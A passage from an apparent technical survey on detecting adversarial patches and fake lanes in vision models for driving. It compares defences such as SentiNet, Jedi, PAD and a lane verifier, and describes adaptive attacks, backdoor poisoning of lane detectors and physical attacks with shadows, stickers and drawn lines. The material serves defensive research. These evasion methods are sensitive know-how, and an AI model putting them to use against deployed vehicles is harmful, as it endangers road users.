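Here A^k is the k-th feature map, Z is its number of cells, and y^c is the raw score of class c before the softmax. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves only evidence for the class. The result is a heatmap, from which SentiNet keeps the cells above 15% of the maximum value.

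This region often includes part of the real object as well as the patch. To separate them, SentiNet cuts the image into segments along its edges and textures, classifies each segment, and takes the two labels with the highest confidence, excluding the original prediction. It then computes heatmaps for these two labels and subtracts the areas they highlight from the first region.

SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 genuine images and counts how many the classifier gives the suspicious label. A large region can also disturb predictions by hiding the object underneath, so as a control SentiNet fills the same region with random noise, pastes it onto the images, and records the classifier's average confidence. High confidence means the region hides little.

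Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sticker makes the model label 90 of the 100 images "toaster", while replacing the sticker's content with noise leaves the average confidence at 0.8. The sticker's content must be responsible, so this is an attack. A crop of a dog's face might make the model label only 5 images "dog". A crop that fills most of the frame might do so for 70, but its noise version would lower the average confidence to perhaps 0.2, which suggests that the crop changes the labels by blocking the view. SentiNet fits a curve around the pairs of values that genuine images produce and flags any image that lies too far beyond it. Like feature squeezing, it needs no attacked images to set its threshold.

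Chou and colleagues also tested SentiNet on models that an attacker had tampered with so that a chosen pattern would trigger a chosen label.

| Model | Attack | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary photographs | Digital patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, ordinary photographs | Printed patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16, faces | Trigger built into the weights | 99.2% | 0.3% |
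| Faster R-CNN, road signs | Trigger built in by poisoned training data | 85.0% | 13.1% |

The digital patch covered about a quarter of the image, so it was conspicuous. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to a coarser heatmap, whose regions included unrelated parts of the image. The printed patch fooled the undefended classifier in all 541 frames that contained it. A 9.8% false-alarm rate is far too high for judging frames individually, but a majority vote over ten frames accepted the whole genuine video and rejected the attacked one.

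SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for segmentation. A car at 45 mph travels about 50 metres in that time. Chou and colleagues accept that the method may be impractical for driving.

The pasting test also depends on the patch being universal. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* describes an attack that optimises a new patch for each image. The attack suppressed YOLOv5's main detection on 77.5% of images, with a median patch area of 8.3% of the image. Its patches don't need to work on other images, and a patch that only hides an object has no label to transfer to another image.

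### Attacks on the heatmap

An attacker who knows about SentiNet could try to keep the patch out of the heatmap. Chou and colleagues found that they could produce almost any heatmap they wanted by making small changes to the whole image. An attacker confined to a patch had much less control, because the heatmap always lit up near the patch.

They then optimised patches both to fool the classifier and to shrink the heatmap over the patch. They varied the relative weight of these aims, made 40 patches for each weighting and placed each patch on 100 images. At the best weighting, about 10% of attempts achieved both aims. This supports the premise that a patch cannot easily be both influential and hidden. However, the test used only one optimisation method, from 2018, and a better one could raise the 10%.

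A later saliency method, *Jujutsu* (2021), detected over 97% of patch attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.67%. But when other researchers tested it on ImageNet photographs, only 10.85% of its outlines overlapped the true patches with an IoU above 0.5. The tests differ, but the results are compatible, because locating a patch roughly is enough to detect an attack but not to cover the patch and repair the image. Precise outlines are even harder to get from saliency in object detectors, because each prediction includes a box's position as well as a class. Most later methods therefore search the pixels or the network's inner features directly.

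### Segment and Complete

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate network trained to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. It blacks out those pixels and passes the image to the unchanged object detector.

The researchers first trained the segmenter on 55,000 images with patches made to attack the detector. They then ran PGD against the segmenter to find patches it would miss, and trained it on those too. This second stage, which is adversarial training of the defence, needs no human labels because the software places each patch, and that placement determines the correct mask.

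An attacker may still leave holes in the mask, so a second step fills them in. Suppose that the patch is a square of s × s pixels. The defence considers every possible square of that size and compares it with the segmenter's mask, counting the pixels on which they differ. If the count is at most a fraction γ of s², the defence blacks out the whole square. The true patch is one of the candidates, which gives a guarantee:

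$$\frac{d_H(\hat{M}, M)}{s^2} \le \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the completed mask covers all of } M$$

Here M is the true patch, M̂ is the segmenter's mask, and d_H is the number of pixels on which they differ. With a 100 × 100 patch and γ = 0.3, the segmenter could get 3,000 pixels wrong and the defence would still cover every pixel of the patch. If the patch size is unknown, the defence repeats the step for several sizes and combines the masks. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who causes more errors than γ allows, so this is not a certified defence.

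The scores below are mAP for a Faster R-CNN detector on COCO photographs with one 100 × 100 patch. The adaptive attacker optimised the patch against the segmenter, the completion step and the detector together.

| Version | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4 |
| Segmenter only | 18.7 |
| With adversarial training of the segmenter | 40.5 |
| With shape completion as well | 44.0 |

The detector scored 49.0 without an attack, and the full method scored 45.0 under an attack that ignored the defence. In this test, an attacker who knew about the defence lowered the score by only one more point. Adversarial training of the segmenter accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over no defence.

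### Jedi and the entropy of a patch

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for disorder in the pixels. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a set of values is:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here p_v is the share of pixels in a small window that have value v. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0, and one in which all 256 brightness values are equally common has an entropy of 8. Adversarial patches had a mean entropy at least about 30% higher than windows from natural photographs. When the researchers optimised a patch starting from a plain square, its entropy rose above the natural average and approached that of random noise. They suggest that a patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area to fool a model on many images.

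Jedi slides a window across the image and keeps the places where entropy exceeds a threshold:

$$t = \mu + (w_1 + w_2)\,\sigma$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from genuine images. The defender sets the weight w₁ according to how cautious they want to be, and w₂ adjusts the threshold for each image. Edges and foliage also have high entropy but tend to produce scattered spots, which Jedi removes. A small autoencoder expands the remaining spots into the likely shape of a patch, and Jedi paints over that shape with the surrounding colours.

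On indoor photographs of people, a patch reduced a detector's average precision from 91.47% to 39.60%, and Jedi restored it to 88.21%. On outdoor photographs, where the background itself was disordered, a patch reduced average precision from 53.22% to 12.17%, and Jedi restored it only to 28.03%. *Saliuitl* (2025) criticises most defences of this kind for depending on a single threshold for what counts as suspicious. *SpaNN* (2025) uses a range of thresholds instead.

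*SpaNN* also gives a version of Jedi that only raises alarms. This version runs the model on the original image and the repaired one, and reports an attack if the two predictions differ. It is a prediction-consistency check that alters only the suspicious region. If Jedi mistakes a leafy bush for a patch, the check raises no alarm unless painting over the bush changes the prediction.

### PAD, Zmask and NutNet

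PAD avoids both attacked training images and assumptions about how disordered a patch is. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, start from the fact that a patch comes from somewhere other than the scene around it. Neighbouring parts of a photograph usually help to predict each other, and a patch should break this relation. PAD measures it by the mutual information between each window and the windows above, below and beside it:

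$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

This is the reduction in uncertainty about window A that comes from knowing window B.

PAD's second clue is image quality. A patch pasted into a photograph has often been compressed differently from the rest of the image, so it changes by a different amount when the image is compressed again. PAD saves the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. It combines the resulting map with the one from the first clue, giving them equal weight, and marks the highest fifth of the values as suspicious. It then uses Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, to divide the image into regions with clean boundaries, and blacks out every region that lies more than half inside the suspicious area.

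The researchers measured how often each method's mask covered at least half of a patch, on images made to fool Faster R-CNN.

| Patch | Segment and Complete | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 100 × 100 pixels | 100% | 40.6% | 100% |
| Printable pattern | 33.7% | 28.9% | 85.9% |
| Natural-looking picture | 0% | 33.2% | 67.0% |

The segmenter in Segment and Complete was trained on noise patches and reliably found only those. PAD did better, but its compression clue suits printed attacks poorly, because the camera records and compresses the patch together with the scene. Jing, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the compression difference between patch and scene may be weaker outside digital tests, and they expect mutual information to matter more there.

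Zmask checks the network's internal features for unusually large values. A patch has to produce such values to outweigh the rest of the image, and Zmask masks the part of the image that causes them. NutNet applies MagNet's idea to regions. It reconstructs the image with a generative model of ordinary images and treats the badly reconstructed parts as patches.

### The 2025 benchmark

The developers of these defences tested them on different patches, detectors and images. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven defences under common conditions, using thirteen attacks and eleven detectors. The attacks produced 94 types of patch, and the researchers added these to photographs from two datasets to make 94,000 images. The researchers had full access to the detectors when they made the patches, but did not take the defences into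 account.

The table gives average precision (AP) for finding people when the patches are meant to hide them. It omits two certified defences, which the benchmark tested separately. The lowest AP is the worst result across all patches and detectors.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.74 | | |
| NutNet | Poor reconstruction | 76.53 | 55.79 | 0.07 s |
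| PAD | Mismatch with the surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | Patches, with a trained detector | 75.94 | 46.93 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 0.83 s |
| AdYOLO | Patches, as an extra class in the detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 0.06 s |
| Segment and Complete | Patches, with a trained segmenter | 60.88 | 20.62 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 3.4 s |
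| Zmask | Over-active features | 56.71 | 6.43 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | Departures from a diffusion model's image statistics | 56.23 | 11.98 | 12 s |

Even the weakest method raised the mean by 25 points, which is strong evidence that finding the region helps against attackers who ignore the defence. The three best means are within 0.6 points of each other, so NutNet's advantages are its worst-case result and its speed. A system running at 20 frames a second has 50 milliseconds to process each frame. On the benchmark's hardware, only Segment and Complete is that fast, although NutNet comes close. *PatchBlock* (2026) addresses the same constraint with a lightweight defence for embedded devices.

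LGS, a 2019 method that smooths areas with sharp pixel changes, beat five later defences. Defences can also make detection worse. The patches affected YOLOv7 less than the other modern YOLO detectors, but its mean AP under attack fell from 65.14 without a defence to 63.66 with NutNet and 56.53 with DIFFender.

The benchmark scores the detector's output after the repair, so its results cannot be converted into miss rates or false-alarm rates. A defence that repairs images well might still raise many false alarms if it also alters many genuine images.

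Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and took 540 photographs of them with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels. The attacks became weaker with distance, and the defences were least effective when the patch was within about 30° of directly facing the camera. Most defences that had done well on digital images also did well on the photographs. PAD was the exception, because it often misidentified people as patches and blacked them out. This is consistent with its compression clue being less reliable on printed patches, as was expected, but the test did not establish that as the cause.

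### Why the best patch locator was not the best defence

NAPGuard outlined patches far more accurately than any other method in the benchmark, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Three results for the T-SEA attack show how loosely outlining accuracy and attack success rate are connected. Overlap here is the IoU between the defence's mask and the true patch, pooled over all images.

| Defence (T-SEA patches) | Overlap with the patch | AP after the defence |
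|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 77.18% | 79.21 |
| PAD | 23.88% | 73.55 |
| Segment and Complete | 21.22% | 48.79 |

PAD and Segment and Complete had almost the same overlap, but their results differed by 25 points. Overlap falls both when a mask misses part of the patch and when it covers background, but these errors have very different effects on the detector. For a patch of 10,000 pixels, a mask that covers 6,000 of them and nothing else has an IoU of 0.6 but leaves 4,000 adversarial pixels in the image. A mask that covers the whole patch and 20,000 pixels of empty wall has an IoU of only 0.33 but removes the attack completely.

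In Zheng and colleagues' example masks, PAD covered large areas of background, while Segment and Complete produced smaller masks that stayed close to the patch. Extra coverage badly harms detection when it hides part of a person, though not when it falls on a wall, as PAD's results on printed patches showed. The defences found large patches more easily than small ones, but detection afterwards was worse, probably because a large patch hides more of the person whether or not the software blacks it out.

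Tarchoun and colleagues argued that imprecise localisation was a main reason why earlier defences failed, but their results are mixed. On natural-looking patches in outdoor photographs, Jedi located 38.80% of patches with an IoU above 0.5 and LGS located 73.11%, yet Jedi restored more of the lost detections. A mask has to disrupt the patch and spare the object, and IoU doesn't directly measure whether it does either.

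### Natural-looking patches

Early patches looked like coloured noise, but newer attacks use generative models to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. The table shows how much six defences raised AP under two noise-like attacks and two natural-looking ones, GNAP and DM-NAP.

| Attack | AP, no defence | Segment and Complete | PAD | AdYOLO | NAPGuard | DIFFender | NutNet |
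|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | +12.22 | +36.98 | +19.73 | +42.64 | +11.01 | +31.46 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | +18.48 | +34.47 | +23.45 | +40.47 | +17.70 | +38.43 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | −0.01 | +9.67 | +2.00 | +7.78 | −5.97 | +7.02 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | +0.19 | +13.36 | +0.93 | +2.78 | +0.85 | +10.09 |

The gains for natural-looking patches are small partly because these attacks are weak. They leave an undefended detector with an AP above 70, so there is little to restore, and NutNet's final score was higher against GNAP (80.50) than against T-SEA (68.03). An attacker who chooses a natural-looking patch gives up much of the attack's strength to avoid detection. But the defences also miss these patches. The masks from Segment and Complete overlapped GNAP patches by 0.07%.

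Earlier researchers thought that natural-looking patches evade defences because their fine detail resembles the background. Zheng and colleagues compared the spatial frequencies of natural-looking and noise-like patches and found little difference. They then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares sets of images using features extracted by a standard network. The noise-like patches were close to each other, while the natural-looking ones were further away. This suggests that a defence trained on noise-like patches fails on natural-looking ones because they are a different sort of image.

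Retraining supports this. After the researchers retrained Segment and Complete on their larger collection, its AP rose from 70.03 to 76.86 under GNAP and from 4.17 to 71.29 under AdvCloak, an attack absent from the new training set. AdYOLO's AP under AdvCloak rose only from 18.29 to 22.36, so more varied training data did not help every design equally.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

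Zheng and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks for the defences. Segment and Complete was easy to bypass, and LGS failed once the attacker also optimised the patch to be smooth. PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender resisted better than NutNet, and attacks on Zmask and Jedi lost much of their strength.

The result for Segment and Complete seems to contradict that of its developers, Liu, Levine and colleagues, who had measured a loss of one point. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a third test, which used adaptive patches against a person detector. Segment and Complete raised AP from 37.3 to 57.1, well short of the 96.2 it reached without an attack. The three tests used different images, detectors and methods for making patches. Liu, Levine and colleagues used PGD to make a separate noise patch for each image, and they had trained the segmenter on patches made the same way.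 Good results against those patches are weaker evidence that the defence works against smoother patches optimised over many images.

Zheng and colleagues say PAD succeeds because it uses Segment Anything, a complex model, and differences in meaning between regions, which together make gradient-based optimisation difficult. They attribute DIFFender's success to the randomness of its diffusion model. Neither explanation rules out an effective patch. If the gradients give no useful direction, PGD fails even when such patches are common, a problem known as gradient masking.

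PAD has many steps that block gradients. It counts pixel values, rounds them during JPEG compression, applies thresholds and selects whole regions. Liu, Levine and colleagues found reason for caution about such steps when they defended a detector with ordinary JPEG compression. They attacked it once ignoring the defence and once using a standard workaround. The workaround applies the real compression but computes the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged.

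| Defence (COCO, 100 × 100 patch) | Attack ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| LGS | 35.2 | 15.9 |

JPEG compression blocked the gradient without making the detector robust. PAD instead uses compression to locate the patch, so the same workaround may not be enough against it. Randomness can also protect less than it first appears to, as with the random cutoff in feature squeezing.

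An attack that needs no gradients would be a better test. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* tries random changes to the patch, reads the detector's scores and moves towards the changes that helped. Its attack needed a median of 1,079 queries per image against an undefended YOLOv5. At 32 seconds a query, the same number against PAD would take more than nine hours for one image, so PAD might appear robust only because it is slow to attack. An attacker may also find it easier to hide a person by making PAD black out that person, an error it already makes on photographs of printed patches.

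The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more convincing because it concerns the patch rather than the difficulty of the search. Both defences look for properties that a strong patch seems to need, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the attack. Tarchoun and colleagues tested this by limiting a patch's entropy during optimisation. Entropy gave them no usable gradient, so they periodically merged similar colours until the patch was under the limit. The resulting patches partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate against the undefended classifier fell from 64% to 8%. Merging colours is crude, and a better search might find stronger low-entropy patches, but the drop is large enough to make the trade-off plausible for small patches.

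Avoiding sharp pixel changes does not involve the same trade-off. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, rewarded smoothness when optimising a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. On COCO photographs, the patch reduced the mAP of SSD, a detector not used in the optimisation, to 32.08, compared with 56.89 for a plain grey patch. Removing the smoothness term weakened the attack on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so the smoothness that defeats LGS also helps the attack on those detectors.

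The trade-off for entropy also depends on the patch being small. Li and colleagues tested adaptive attacks that used a pattern printed over a person's whole outfit, and measured Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) in detecting people.

| Defence | Printed patch | Patterned clothing (AdvTexture) | Camouflage clothing (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
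| Segment and Complete | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Jedi gave the best protection against the patch, but none of these defences was of practical use against the clothing. Clothing gives the attacker a large area, so the attack doesn't have to be concentrated in one small region. Covering the pattern would not restore the detection, because it would also cover most of the person, but a defender who finds the pattern could still raise an alarm. Li and colleagues instead propose adversarially training the detector, which doesn't require searching for the region.

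## The case for classifying detected lanes and objects as real or fake

Searching for the attacked region works poorly when the attack covers a large area or looks like part of the scene. A defender can instead check the perception model's outputs. In lane verification, a second model classifies whether the pixels along each detected line show a lane marking. A similar check for objects classifies each detected pedestrian or road sign as real or only a picture of one.

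### Why judging a lane should be easier than finding one

In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) divide secure lane detection into two tasks. A detector has to find an unknown number of lines in a constantly changing scene, while a verifier receives the coordinates of one line and only has to classify it as real or fake. They argue that a much smaller network can verify lines, and that engineers can train and update it without changing the detector. The verifier doesn't use the detector's internal features, so in principle it works with any detector that outputs lines.

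The verifier removes fake lanes so that the car doesn't follow them, but it doesn't try to recover the real ones. Removal is still useful because a car that finds no lanes can warn the driver, whereas one following a fake lane behaves as if nothing were wrong.

### Turning a curved lane into a straight strip

Lane lines bend left or right and converge with distance, so the same marking can take many shapes in an image. To remove this variation before classification, the verifier fits a cubic curve to the detected points by least squares. At each point on the curve, it takes a row of pixels across the curve, centred on that point. It then turns the rows horizontal, stacks them, and resizes the result to a strip of 128 × 40 pixels.

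If the curve is written as x = p(y), where y is the height in the image, the strip before resizing is:

$$S(i,j) = I\big(p(y_i) + j\,n_x,\; y_i + j\,n_y\big), \qquad (n_x, n_y) = \frac{(1,\,-p'(y_i))}{\sqrt{1 + p'(y_i)^2}}$$

Here, I is the image, i numbers the points along the curve, j is the distance from the curve in pixels, and p′ is the slope. Where the line runs straight up the image, p′ is 0 and the row is horizontal. Where the line leans by 45°, the row tilts by 45° too, so it still crosses the line at a right angle.

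On a real lane, the marking runs down the middle of the strip. If the detector reports a curve that leaves the marking, the marking drifts to one side of the strip, leaving only bare road in the middle.

The classifier has two convolutional layers and one linear layer. Each convolutional filter covers 3 × 3 cells and moves three cells at a time, so the two layers reduce the strip to a grid of 14 × 4 cells, each summarising a block of 9 × 9 pixels. The linear layer uses this grid to classify the strip as real or fake.

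### Training on curves that drift away

No dataset of fake lanes existed, so Xu, Ju and Wagner made one from TuSimple, a set of labelled highway images. They used the labelled lanes as real examples. For fake ones, they generated curves that start on a real lane but deviate from it at greater distances from the camera.

An image contains only a few real lanes but can yield any number of fake ones. With an ordinary loss, the many easy fakes could dominate training. The researchers therefore used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well:

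$$FL(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

Here p is the probability the network gives the correct answer, and γ controls how strongly the loss discounts easy examples. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary loss, and a difficult lane with p = 0.3 counts about 23 times as much as an easy one with p = 0.95. With γ = 2, a common choice, the difficult lane counts about 4,600 times as much. Xu, Ju and Wagner chose their settings by experiment.

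They also used adversarial training, and weighted the loss to penalise an accepted fake lane more than a rejected real one.

### Results on LaneNet

The test used LaneNet, a segmentation-based lane detector, on 2,782 TuSimple images. For each attack, the researchers chose a false lane pattern and ran projected gradient descent until LaneNet's output stopped getting closer to it. The bounded attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255. The patch attacks could set pixels freely inside a 100 × 100 pixel square, about 7% of the image. One version kept the patch at that size, like a sticker on the lens. The other shrank it with distance, like a sheet about three feet square lying on the road.

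The researchers set the threshold so that the verifier flagged 5% of real lanes in a separate validation set. The last column gives the IoU between the attacker's target and the lanes that remained after the check.

| Attack | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Overlap with the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, no verifier | 0% | 100% | 0.720 |
| Bounded, non-adaptive | 4.0% | 3.9% | 0.031 |
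| Bounded, adaptive | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.046 |
| Fixed patch, no verifier | 0% | 100% | 0.205 |
| Fixed patch, adaptive | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.001 |
| Shrinking patch, no verifier | 0% | 100% | 0.082 |
| Shrinking patch, adaptive | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0.002 |

The bounded attack gave the attacker full control of LaneNet's output, erasing every real lane and producing fake ones that matched the target more closely than LaneNet's normal output matches real lanes. The verifier removed most of the fake lanes and slowed the whole system only slightly, from 29.8 to 27 frames a second.

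The patch results are less convincing than their low miss rates suggest. A patch changed LaneNet's output only near the patch, so it could not produce a whole fake lane. To make the attack more stable, the researchers built the strip from the curve the attacker wanted instead of the one LaneNet reported. In a car, the reported line might follow the real marking except for a bend near the patch, which would probably be harder for the verifier to classify as fake.

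In an ablation testing how simple the verifier can be, a linear classifier missed 96.6% of the fake lanes in the bounded attack and flagged 4.9% of the real ones. Flagging 5% of all lanes at random would give almost the same result. Verification may be easier than detection, but it still requires a network that can recognise local patterns.

### The choice of threshold

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a system that classifies several lines in every frame. If each frame had two real lines and errors on them were independent, the verifier would reject at least one of them in nearly 10% of frames. The researchers also reported miss rates at stricter thresholds.

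| False-alarm rate | Bounded, non-adaptive | Bounded, adaptive | Fixed patch, adaptive | Shrinking patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the verifier accepts about half of the fake lanes from the adaptive bounded attack, although its AUC of 0.971 for that attack suggests a much better check. The headline detection rates of 90% or more apply only if a car can tolerate losing about one real lane in twenty.

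Detection rates stay higher in the patch columns, at 90% or more even at 1%. Those columns are the relevant ones if an attacker can alter the road but not the image file, though the doubt about how the researchers built the strips still applies.

### An adaptive attack in two stages

An adaptive attacker has to make LaneNet report a fake lane and make the verifier accept it. Xu, Ju and Wagner could not optimise for both together because no gradient passed through the step that fits the curve and straightens the lane, so they attacked in two stages. First they changed the image until LaneNet reported the target lane. Then they extracted the straightened strip, changed it until the verifier accepted it, and copied the changed pixels back to their original places.

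The second stage doesn't account for LaneNet, so it can undo some of the first stage's work. When the researchers tested this by repeating both stages up to four times, the attack grew weaker, with the miss rate falling from 9.8% to 4.4%. An attacker could stop after the first round, but even the 9.8% comes from one imperfect attack, and a better one could exceed it.

A joint attack does not look difficult to build. The attacker chooses the fake lane in advance, so the curve can stay fixed while the pixels change. With a fixed curve, straightening only copies or averages pixel values, and gradients pass through that easily. The attacker could then minimise a combined loss:

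$$L(\delta) = L_{\text{detector}}(x+\delta,\ \text{target lane}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{verifier}}(S_{\text{target}}(x+\delta),\ \text{real})$$

Here δ is the change to the image, S_target straightens the image along the chosen curve, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Xu, Ju and Wagner left a differentiable attack to future work. Adversarial training gives the verifier some protection against such an attack, but they did not measure how much.

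### Fake lanes that look like real markings

The verifier compares a reported line with the visible road, so it can reject a line that follows bare asphalt. But if someone put a bright line on the road itself, the strip would show a marking down the middle, as it would for a real lane. Jing and colleagues' stickers on the Tesla's road are an attack of this kind, and none of the verifier's training fakes resemble them.

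Drawn lines are also effective. Sato and Chen tested one detector from each of their four families in 40 simulated highway scenarios. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the car more than 0.735 metres in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds, which is enough for a car in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane to touch the lane line. The attacker could choose only the drawn line's width and where it started and ended.

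| Detector | Family | Dirty-road patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Anchor-based | 78% | 90% |
| UltraFast | Row-wise | 75% | 83% |
| SCNN | Segmentation | 78% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | Curve-fitting | 48% | 30% |

Against two of the four detectors, a plain white line was a more effective attack than a patch optimised with full access to the model. Differences between detectors could also affect the verifier, which is claimed to work with any of them. Its developers tested it only with LaneNet, a segmentation model, and other types of detector could produce fake lanes of different shapes.

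Sunlight can mislead lane detectors, as paint can. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attacker putting up a canopy with two long holes on private land beside a road. Sunlight passing through the holes forms two bright stripes inside the canopy's shadow, which the paper calls "negative shadows". A genetic algorithm chose the stripes' length, width, position and angle to mislead three recent detectors, including CLRerNet. In simulation, up to 100% of runs ended in a violation such as driving into oncoming traffic. On a real road, a car with a Comma 3X driver-assistance device left its lane. In a study of human observers, 83.6% did not notice the pattern. Tracking lanes over time with a Kalman filter, which predicts where each line should appear next, blocked between 58.5% and 68.0% of the false lanes.

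A verifier could learn to detect some of these fakes if its training data included stickers, projected lines and patches of sunlight. Xu, Ju and Wagner suggest tailoring the fake examples to expected attacks. But a carefully painted line may be physically identical to a legitimate marking, and a narrow strip around it contains little evidence of who painted it. The defender would need the road layout, a map or earlier frames to tell them apart.

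### Hidden, shifted and bent lanes

A verifier also has nothing to classify when the detector reports no lanes. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can cause this by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds an object, such as a traffic cone or a patch of mud, to some of the images and changes their labels. The trained detector then works normally unless the object is in the image. The method picks the position where the object most affects the detector's loss and uses a diffusion model to paint it there. Averaged over four detectors, it raised the attack success rate by 10.87% over earlier methods.

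They made lanes disappear, shift sideways or rotate. The effects on a verifier would probably differ:

| Effect of the attack | What the verifier would receive |
|---|---|
| All lanes disappear | Nothing |
| All lanes shift sideways by a fixed distance | A strip with the marking off-centre or missing throughout |
| A lane rotates from some point onwards | A strip in which the marking drifts to one side |

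A rotated lane closely resembles the training fakes, so the verifier has the best chance of catching it. Unlike those fakes, a shifted lane never starts on a real marking. If the shift is small, the marking stays inside the strip, and the verifier would have to judge how far off-centre the marking can be before the lane counts as fake.

Xu, Ju and Wagner did not test the dirty-road patch of Sato and colleagues, which also bends detected lines away from their markings. The patches they did test were much smaller and had no limits on colour. The dirty-road patch covers the lane, so it could also change the pixels in the strip along a long stretch of the line.

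### What a car can do after rejecting a lane

A car can still go off course after a verifier rejects a bent lane. If the verifier removed only the lane lines, OpenPilot's planner could fall back on the predicted path, which the dirty-road patch also bends.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, changed the planner to deal with this. When overall confidence falls below a threshold, their system switches to a second network that estimates the uncertainty of each lane point. The total variance has two parts:

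$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{model}}^2$$

The network learns to output the data variance, which reflects noise in the image. To get the model variance, the system runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predicted points move. It then shifts each lane line by its uncertainty to get a cautious boundary, and gives more weight to the side with less uncertainty. The final path is a mixture:

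$$p = (1-c)\,p_{\text{cautious}} + c\,p_{\text{OpenPilot}}$$

Here c is the overall confidence, so if c is 0.2, the cautious path gets 80% of the weight. The system also stores the outputs of the last seven frames, covering 0.35 seconds, and uses the output with the highest confidence. Under the dirty-road attack, these changes reduced the car's sideways deviation by 55% to 90% compared with the original OpenPilot.

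The trigger is the weak point, because the attacked network computes the confidence score. An attacker who also optimised for high confidence might prevent the switch. A separate verifier would give the planner a trigger that does not depend on that network, although an adaptive attacker could target the verifier too.

### Lane detection in shadows and reflections

Highway images in good conditions are an easy test for a verifier. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving simulator to test seven lane detectors against 14 natural disturbances, such as tyre marks, glare and the shadows of railings. The table gives the average drop in accuracy and F1 score for each kind of disturbance. Accuracy is the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score combines the share of reported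 lanes that are real with the share of real lanes found.

| Disturbance | Drop in accuracy (points) | Drop in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic blocking the view | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |

At the highest severity, accuracy fell by an average of 19 points and F1 by 34. Some railings let through bright lines of sunlight that look much like lane markings, a natural version of the canopy attack.

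According to Zhang and colleagues, TuSimple lacks road damage, shadows and reflections. The lane verifier's training and test images both came from TuSimple, so its 5% false-alarm rate was not measured on real lanes partly hidden by glare or shade. A verifier trained on clear markings could reject many such lanes as fake. LaneATT, a lane detector also trained on TuSimple, gives a rough idea of how much performance could drop. Its F1 score was 96.77 on TuSimple's test images and 48.34 on the simulated ones, though part of that drop comes from the move to simulated images. Zhang and colleagues tested defences that change how the detector is trained, but they did not test a verifier.

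Systems that build a local map from several cameras are also replacing lane detection. According to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, these systems tend to predict symmetrical roads. Even without an attack, one of them, VectorMapNet, mapped 60 of 100 asymmetrical scenes, such as forks, as symmetrical. A flashlight or a patch beside the road can trigger the same error. The false road edge often crosses open road where there is no boundary, a kind of mismatch that a verifier could detect. But the map shows the road from above and combines six camera views, so the straightening step would need redesigning.

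The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still lists the lane verifier with SentiNet as a defence that acts on a detector's output. Later work on lane detection has mostly focused on new attacks, benchmarks and training methods, and the 2021 experiments remain the main evidence for lane verification.

### Telling real road signs from projected ones

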